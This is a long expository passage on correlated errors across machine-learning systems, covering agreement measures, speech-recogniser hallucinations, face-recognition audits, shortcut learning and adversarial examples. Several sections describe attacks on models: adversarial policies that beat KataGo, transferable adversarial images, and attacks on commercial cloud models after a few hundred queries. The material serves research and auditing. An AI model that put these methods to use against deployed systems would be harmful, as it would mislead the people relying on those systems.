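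Both models describe the average pair of systems that the methods could produce. The formula also holds for two finished systems that always give the same output for the same input, if $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are each set to 1 where the corresponding system fails and 0 elsewhere. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two systems' failure rates and $P_{AB}$ is the share of inputs on which both fail, the covariance of these values is $P_{AB}-P_AP_B$. Here, errors count as correlated when this difference is positive.

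### An example with numbers

The two systems from earlier, A and B, each fail on 5% of inputs. For each system, a tenth of inputs are hard, and it fails on those 41% of the time. It fails on the rest 1% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05.

Suppose systems A and B each fail on 41% of a hard tenth of cases and 1% of the rest, which is 5% overall, and their failures are independent within each group of cases. If the same tenth is hard for both, they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169, so B fails in 0.0169 / 0.05, or 34%, of the cases where A does. If their hard tenths do not overlap, they fail together with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0009, so B fails in only 1.8% of the cases where A does, which is below its overall rate of 5%.

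| Overlap of the hard tenths | Both fail | B fails where A failed | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0169 | 34% | 0.0144 |
| 1% of all inputs | 0.0025 | 5% | 0 |
| None | 0.0009 | 1.8% | −0.0016 |

The middle row shows the overlap expected if the two systems fail independently, a tenth of a tenth. The systems have the same failure rate in all three rows, so comparing failure rates would not distinguish the three cases.

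A benchmark of only hard inputs can also hide a shared weakness that a representative sample would reveal. Suppose the two systems with complete overlap are tested only on the tenth of inputs that is hard for both. Each fails on 41% of these inputs, and both fail on 0.41², or about 17%, the rate expected if their failures were independent. The test shows no correlation because every input in it is equally hard.

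### Measures for trained models

Researchers who compare trained models use several measures of shared error, which differ partly in whether two different wrong answers count as a shared failure. Joseph had raised the same issue against Knight and Leveson, who counted a failure whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if their errors differed. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it cannot produce an answer when one is needed.

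Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two systems is right. It equals $P_A+P_B-2P_{AB}$ and is zero if both fail on exactly the same inputs.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for chance. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}=(1-P_A)(1-P_B)+P_AP_B$ the share that independence would predict. Then

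$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 means that their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less. The numerator equals twice the covariance $P_{AB}-P_AP_B$, which links this measure to Littlewood and Miller's model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines error correlation as the correlation between the two records of ones and zeros. If both systems fail equally often, the Pearson correlation between these records equals error consistency.

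Neither measure accounts for which wrong answer a system gave, but a third, agreement when both err, does. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If each question has three wrong options and the models pick among them at random, they agree 33% of the time. On a set of questions with up to ten options, most of them with the full ten, random picks agree 12.7% of the time. An observed rate of 40% is therefore slightly above chance on the first set and about three times chance on the second.

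Picking at random is a generous assumption, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They divide the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. If $W$ is this ratio, then

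$$W_{\text{exp}}=\frac{P_AP_B}{P_A+P_B-P_AP_B}\,h,\qquad \kappa_W=\frac{W-W_{\text{exp}}}{1-W_{\text{exp}}}$$

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is, assuming they err independently. The factor $h$ is the probability that two wrong answers match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the wrong answers of all the other models in their study. If every model in the study has the same misconception, $h$ rises and $\kappa_W$ falls, so $\kappa_W$ measures only what two models share beyond what most models share. The uncorrected $W$ is also worth checking for anyone concerned about a mistake common to the whole industry.

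The measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. In the table below, five systems answer ten questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. A tick marks a right answer, and x, y and z are the wrong options.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | x | x | x | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Q | y | y | z | z | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
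| R | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | x | y | z | x | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| S | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | x | ✓ |
| T | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | x |

With $h$ set to one third, the results are:

| Measure | P and Q | P and R | S and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right or wrong | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Error inconsistency | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Error consistency | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Agreement when both err | 0% | 100% | undefined |
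| Chance-corrected wrong-answer agreement | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

P and Q fail on exactly the same questions, so they have the highest possible error consistency. But they never give the same wrong answer, and P and R score higher on the two measures that compare wrong answers. Which ranking matters depends on the use. Someone who runs P and Q side by side and investigates every disagreement will catch all of P's mistakes, but adding Q doesn't help if the goal is for at least one of them to be right. The 100% for P and R comes from a single question, and agreement when both err is only informative when there are many joint failures.

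S and T give the same answer more often than any other pair in the table because both are usually right, yet they have no error in common. Two systems that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if their failures never coincide. Error inconsistency has the same weakness. For the systems in the example with hard tenths, it is 6.6% if the hard tenths coincide and 9.8% if they don't overlap, which is a small difference given that joint failures are almost 19 times as common in the first case. Error consistency separates the two cases better, at 0.30 for the first and −0.03 for the second.

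The rate at which two sepsis alert systems agree when both are wrong can't show whether they fail together, because it is always 100%. Each system either raises an alert or doesn't, so when both are wrong about a patient, they are wrong in the same way. A hospital should instead count the patients both systems miss and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

A chatbot and a sepsis score have no inputs in common, so none of these measures can compare them. For models that developers have fine-tuned from one base model for different tasks, Li and colleagues instead correlate the models' average errors, each on its own test set. This can show whether a weak base model tends to produce products that fail often, but not whether those products fail in the same way. To learn that, researchers have to describe a type of failure precisely enough to look for it in both systems, and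 then test each one separately.

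## Same task, different methods

Comparing systems that do the same task by different methods can show whether their shared failures come from the task or the method. If the task itself makes an input hard, systems should fail on it whatever method they use, but if the method makes it hard, a system that uses a different one should often succeed. Researchers have made such comparisons with photographs, speech, faces and the board game Go.

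### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "tabby cat". Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 of them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their reference model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters across the image. They paired it with other models and grouped the pairs by what set the second model apart:

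- only the random numbers at the start of training;
- the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure, such as how far each step moves the parameters (51 models);
- the architecture (17 models);
- the training objective (2 models);
- the training data (12 models).

Among models of similar accuracy (74% to 78%), error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of two models gets right, rose from each group to the next.

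ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly. ALIGN, the model whose training differed most, had learned to match pictures with captions instead of choosing from a list of labels, and it classified 75.5% correctly. Combining the two models' predictions, with the more confident model usually prevailing, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

That figure limits how far their errors can overlap. Such a pair is rarely right when both models are wrong, so both failed on at most about 17% of the images. The share would have been about 6% if their failures were independent, and 23.5% if ALIGN had failed wherever ResNet-50 did. The paper describes the errors of such pairs as "uncorrelated", but the result is compatible with substantial correlation.

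The kinds of image each model did poorly on also varied with its training. CLIP, another model that learned from captions, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. Models with different architectures but the same training data also had different strengths, but these didn't correspond to particular subjects. It is unclear how much of CLIP's difference came from its data and how much from its objective, because the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both, and only two models differed in objective alone.

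In 2019 Mania and colleagues found that accurate classifiers rarely fail on images that less accurate ones get right, which suggested that method hardly matters. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this happened because the best classifiers of the time had all learned in much the same way. The models they studied themselves all date from 2021 or earlier. Training on captions was unusual then but has since become common, so two current products may differ less in this respect than ResNet-50 and ALIGN did.

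### Invented text and misheard words

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. They used 13,140 short clips from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran the clips twice and looked for passages that were longer than the real speech and differed between the runs. They then confirmed by hand that Whisper had added words nobody said in 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker stopped at the point where Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added a line thanking the audience for watching. Other additions described violence or attributed an illness to the speaker.

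The researchers then ran the 187 clips through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable invented text in the transcripts and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 187 clips were ones on which Whisper had failed. The results show that the other products don't fail on the same clips as Whisper, but we learn less from them about whether another product invents text on clips that Whisper handles well. Suppose another product also invented text in 1.4% of clips, independently of Whisper. The chance of seeing no invented text in 187 clips would be 0.986^187, or about 7%. That is small but not negligible for one product, though it is very unlikely that all five had this fault and none showed it.

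A later audit by several of the same researchers tested all six companies' products directly, rather than starting from Whisper's failures. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 6,185 longer clips from the same archive through the products in October 2023. They confirmed invented text in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them of speakers with aphasia, and found none in the other products' transcripts. They reviewed only some of the transcripts by hand, so 56 is a minimum.

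The same six products did fail alike on ordinary errors. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. In every product, this rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Microsoft's rate was 9% for the control group and 17% for speakers with aphasia. RevAI had the lowest rates, at 6% and 12%. The average across the six products was 11.7% for speakers with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 30.5% for those with global aphasia, the most severe.

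However, the products' ranking changed from one group of speakers to another. Whisper came third of six for anomic aphasia, which is mild, and last for global aphasia, the most severe type.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues had earlier found a similar shared weakness in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), which tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five products did worse on Black speakers. The researchers traced the gap to how the systems process sound, not to vocabulary or grammar, and suspected that the companies had trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. Rival companies can end up missing the same kinds of speech without sharing any data if each collects the recordings that are easiest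 to find.

Invented text probably has a different cause. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Whisper produces text much as a chatbot's language model does, and that competitors weren't yet using such models in the same way. Long pauses may cause Whisper to invent text because it has to continue the transcript with little speech to guide it. Whisper did invent text more often in clips with a larger share of silence.

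If that is right, other companies' products should also begin to invent text once they use language models. There is now some evidence that they do. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several newer recognisers on noise clips whose correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and a system listed as Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. At least the first two generate their transcripts with a large language model. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because none of the tests replaced only the language model.

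*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper itself produced text for 40.3% of inputs in a test on non-speech audio by Barański and colleagues, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The newer systems were tested on different clips, so these rates can't be used to rank Whisper against them. None of the rates applies to ordinary recordings, where most of the audio is speech. The claim that only Whisper invents text fit the products that the two audits tested in 2023 and early 2024, but it was a poor guide to later ones.

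A fault can also reach other models through training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on transcripts generated by Whisper. Both models could therefore have learned to imitate text that Whisper invented. Developers can limit this by filtering the transcripts. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, who made Distil-Whisper, discarded those that differed too much from human transcripts. They reported in 2023 that their model was less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

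### Face analysis and face matching

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The test set had 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

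In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The first audit's findings therefore also applied to two products it hadn't examined, which had the same type of failure and, very roughly, the same size of failure. The three companies named in the audit all released better versions within months, but Amazon's and Kairos's products still had the fault half a year after the results became public. Nobody had measured those two products earlier, so they may have improved somewhat, but clearly not enough.

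The most likely shared cause is again the training data, though this is a guess because the companies have not published what they trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the faces in one widely used research collection and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women later fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, so the photographs weren't too hard to classify correctly.

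Many people took *Gender Shades* as a finding about face matching, the kind of face recognition that matters to the police. A matching system compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. In early 2019, Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services objected that results from face analysis, such as guessing gender, are not evidence about the accuracy of face matching, because the two use different technology. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has bias in its others too.

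Later that year, NIST tested face matching directly, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) too objects to the use of gender classification studies to condemn face matching, but it reports that most of the matching algorithms also worked better for some groups than for others. False matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

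Amazon was right about the rates, since nobody could have calculated these ratios from errors in guessing gender. Buolamwini's reply is easier to defend as advice on what to test next. Even for that purpose, *Gender Shades* would have been an incomplete guide, because its photographs of parliamentarians didn't include American Indians. NIST found that algorithms from American developers had their highest false match rates for that group.

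When the report came out, Grother said that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms", but that most of the algorithms had demographic differences. These statements are compatible because unequal performance was common enough to expect in an untested algorithm, while its size varied so much that one algorithm's ratio was of little use for predicting another's. Some of the algorithms had very small differences, and these were also among the most accurate.

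Algorithms from Asian developers were an exception. They did not have the large gap in error rates between Asian and white faces that American ones had. NIST did not investigate the cause, but training data is again a plausible explanation, since developers in Asia may have had more Asian faces to train on. The report covers algorithms from 2018 and 2019, so its ratios shouldn't be applied to products that have replaced them.

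### A blind spot in Go programs

The inputs so far were ones a product might meet in normal use, but attackers can also search for inputs that make a system fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead.

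The researchers trained an opponent that learned only from games against KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be stronger than any human, but lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the opponent then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only a move before the capture.

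Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. The weakness may be mostly specific to KataGo, or the other programs may share it but reply differently to the moves that lead up to it. The win rates don't show which, because the opponent had learned to anticipate only KataGo's replies.

People could adapt the strategy to a program's replies. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the opponent's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program that a stranger was running on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players then used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs shared KataGo's type of failure, even though the exact play that defeated KataGo rarely worked against them.

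The defeated programs all used convolutional networks, so researchers tested whether that architecture caused the shared weakness. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the board to one another instead of scanning it with small filters. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the program came close to superhuman strength and that the original strategy still worked against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried the change of architecture as one of three defences, and none of the three withstood opponents trained against it.

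So convolution is not necessary for this failure. Self-play training is a more likely cause, since the new program learned the same way. Two copies of a program that both play sensibly may seldom create such rings, so training would give them little practice with them. KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind, and the original opponent then lost almost every game. After more training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, again by using a ring. This suggests that a lack of examples was part of the problem, but adding a few did not remove the weakness. A clearer test would need a program of similar strength that had learned some other way.

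The weakness also had little effect on ordinary play. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Ring positions were so rare that they hardly affected the programs' failure rates, and comparing the programs on a million normal games might have revealed no shared failure. But an attacker who knows the strategy will keep creating ring positions.

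### Inputs that every product gets wrong

Someone whose voice assistant doesn't understand them can buy another, but that helps only if the new one fails on different speech. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines how often no alternative works. It uses records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. In each comparison, three products processed the same data for the same task: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, or deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

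In all 11 datasets, the three products failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table shows four of these datasets. The last column is the three failure rates multiplied together.

| Dataset | Most accurate product fails | All three fail | All three fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
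| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% |

In each of these datasets, the other two products also failed on more than half of the inputs that the best product got wrong. Shared failures exceed chance most where the products are most accurate. On spoken commands, all three failed on the same clip only 1% of the time, but that is about 260 times as often as expected if their failures were independent.

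Toups and colleagues write about people whom every system fails, but the data consist of separate pictures, clips and reviews. A person whom all three products misunderstand once may succeed on the next attempt. The figures would matter more if the systems repeatedly failed on the same people's voices or faces, but we can't tell from these totals whether they do.

When one company's product got better from one year to the next, only 10% of the newly correct answers were on inputs that both other products had got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Amazon's product for judging reviews, for example, corrected its answers on 78 reviews that all three products had got wrong in 2020. By 2021 it had also made 78 new mistakes on reviews that the other two got wrong, so the number of joint failures stayed the same.

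One explanation for shared failures is that some inputs are hard for any system, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Toups and colleagues tried a simple version with one group of easy inputs and one of hard ones. It matched the data only if about a quarter of the inputs were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They also looked at pictures of faces that ten people had labelled by emotion. The more those people disagreed, the more often all three products failed, but the products also failed together on some pictures that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

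Disagreement among the labellers may also mean that some of the labels are wrong. If a neutral face is labelled sad, three products that correctly answer "neutral" all count as failing. When products are very accurate, wrong labels could account for a large part of the excess joint failures, because even a few wrong labels can outnumber the joint failures expected by chance.

The best evidence on difficulty comes from a smaller medical comparison with more reliable labels. Two models and two dermatologists judged whether the skin growths in 656 photographs were malignant, which biopsies had already established. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models'. The models' errors overlapped on the photographs that both dermatologists got wrong, but on those that both got right, the models failed together no more often than chance would predict. Much of the shared failure therefore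 seems to come from the difficulty of the photographs.

But difficulty doesn't fully explain the joint failures there either. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' errors showed no such pattern. Too few pictures of dark skin in both models' training data would produce this difference, though the comparison can't confirm the cause.

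The makers of the commercial products may have used the same public datasets, architectures or pretrained components, and Toups and colleagues expect that this explains some of the joint failures. They couldn't check, because the companies disclose so little about how they built the products. Checking would require a set of models whose training is known well enough to compare them one difference at a time, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had with their image classifiers.

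## Different tasks: which kinds of failure recur

When two systems do different tasks, researchers have to look for a type of failure in each system separately, then check whether it has the same cause in both. Several types occur in systems as different as X-ray readers, robots and chatbots. Others come from the people or software around the model and would occur even if no part of the system had been trained.

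### Shortcuts

A neural network that recognises cows in a meadow may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because grass was a good enough clue in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly unrelated failures come from shortcuts like this one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also work on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers changed the positions, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned to go by position. They note that a convolutional network could not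 have taken this shortcut. The architecture therefore influences which shortcut a model takes from those the data make available.

Real data contain more than three such rules. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A model that could identify the hospital would therefore have strong evidence about the diagnosis without using the part of the image that shows the lungs.

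A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from those two sources. It used, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the tokens wouldn't have prevented this, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the source.

The researchers measured the pneumonia models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. When all the images come from one hospital, a model can't use the hospital to predict which patients have pneumonia.

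To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built five training sets of the same size. Each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
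| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and, broadly, worse on images from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

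Other medical models have used different shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives as examples pen marks on photographs of skin and the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The Northside model had a very similar fault, since it counted a missing lactate test as a good sign. In both cases the training data recorded what doctors already suspected, and the model used that information to make its predictions.

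Language models also take shortcuts in tasks unrelated to medicine. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained a language-model agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, on a mixture of maths problems and factual questions, with a tag suggesting web search planted in the factual questions. When the researchers later put the tag on maths problems, for which searching is useless, the agent searched much more often. On the paper's scale of extra searches, the increase was 39.2 on one set of problems and 19.9 on another.

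The reverse experiment mostly failed. A tag suggesting computer code, planted in the maths problems, had little effect on factual questions, with an increase of 3.8 on one set. Both tags indicated the kind of question equally well, but during training the agent had improved steadily at factual questions and hardly at all at maths. Perhaps a model only attaches a cue to behaviour it is learning at the time. A misleading cue in the training data doesn't prove that the model uses it.

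*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) supports the idea that timing matters. In its experiments, image classifiers relied on texture if it predicted the label well early in training. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures often didn't help if texture still predicted the label. Making texture less predictive early on did help, but further training on pictures with the texture shortcut quickly undid the benefit. A base model developer's precautions against shortcuts may therefore not survive fine-tuning by others.

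Robots are a harder case because they can fail for so many other reasons, such as dropping an object. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a definition that separates shortcuts from clumsiness. Let $T$ be the task in the spoken or written instruction, $U$ the visual information the robot needs for it, $Z$ an irrelevant feature of the scene, and $A$ the action. In training, $T$ and $Z$ tend to occur together. The intended and the shortcut rules are

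$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. Suppose a robot always practised picking up a cup on a red mat and opening a drawer beside a blue one. The test is to ask for the cup on the blue mat. If the robot drops the cup, it is clumsy. If it goes for the drawer, it has learned to follow the mat instead of the instruction.

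Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the test questions contain the same cues as the training data. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four leading models questions about pictures from six standard benchmarks but withheld the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, likewise found that leading models often answered medical questions correctly without the accompanying images.

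These results show that a model can guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions alone. A model could still use the picture when it has one and rely on the wording only when it doesn't, so the results don't prove that models ignore pictures.

The same type of failure occurs in tasks as different as reading X-rays and controlling robots, and it has the same general cause, a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. One remedy also applies across tasks, which is to test on inputs where the cue and the right answer disagree. But the specific cue differs, so knowing about the metal tokens in X-rays doesn't help us find the tag that makes an agent search the web, and we can't predict how often the agent will do so from the X-ray results.

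Animals may also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. The story is an anecdote that a colleague passed on years later, but it fits the idea that shortcuts come from learning on limited examples rather than from anything specific to artificial neural networks.

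### Small changes that cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. If $x$ is a picture with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a picture $x'$ such that

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq y$$

where $f$ is the model and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which changes to the pixels increase its error most. An attacker who doesn't know them can build the example on a substitute model and try it on the real target. If it works there too, researchers say that the example transfers. In the terms used here, a failing input has carried over from one model to another.

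Failures can transfer even between very different methods. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of model to read handwritten digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine (which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples on either side) and a nearest-neighbour model (which copies the label of the most similar training examples). They altered digits to fool one model, then tested the other models on the altered digits.

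The decision tree misread between 47% and 89% of the digits altered to fool other models, while the neural network misread between 0.8% and 38%. When all five models voted, the majority still misread up to 44%, so combining different methods gave only partial protection. The researchers also attacked digit-reading models that they had built with Amazon's and Google's services, without knowing what methods the services used. After 800 queries to each model, they could make the Amazon model misread 96% of inputs and the Google model 89%.

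The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair, because the alterations aimed at the decision tree were about a tenth the size of the others. It also covers only one easy task. But it does show that neural networks aren't the only models with this weakness, which is relevant to Epic's current sepsis score because that score consists of decision trees. It doesn't show how often a small change to a laboratory value would flip an alert, and someone would need both a motive and access to the records to make such a change.

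Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation of why the examples transfer. They call any measurable pattern in an input a feature. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$E[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

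$$E\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Some features help a model identify ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to see can reverse what they indicate. Training rewards features only for helping with identification, so the model learns these fragile ones along with the rest.

To test this, the researchers used a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they might slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that a trained model called it a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. They then trained a new model on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The invisible alterations must have contained real information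 about what cats look like in photographs.

If fragile features are in the pictures themselves, two models trained separately will pick up many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on pictures they had altered to fool ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, though five is a small sample. The researchers acknowledge that Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that don't rely on fragile features, so adversarial examples must have other causes too.

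Unlike shortcuts as defined earlier, fragile features predict the right answer in the world as well as in training. A test in a new hospital can expose a model that relies on metal tokens, but not one that relies on fragile features, which cause errors only when someone tampers with the input.

The explanation also implies that transfer depends on how far two models learn the same features, and architecture affects that. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs to fool ResNet-50 and then tested other models on them. The table gives the percentage each model got wrong under three methods of alteration. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, and ViT is a vision transformer.

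| Attack method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, a basic method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

These percentages include any photograph that a model would have got wrong without the alteration, so the 7.5% for the transformer may contain few real transfers. The bottom row shows that the transformer's low rate in the top row was mostly due to a weakness of the attack, rather than to transformers resisting attacks built on convolutional networks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a still higher rate of 71.3% from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, using broader changes that follow the content of the picture.

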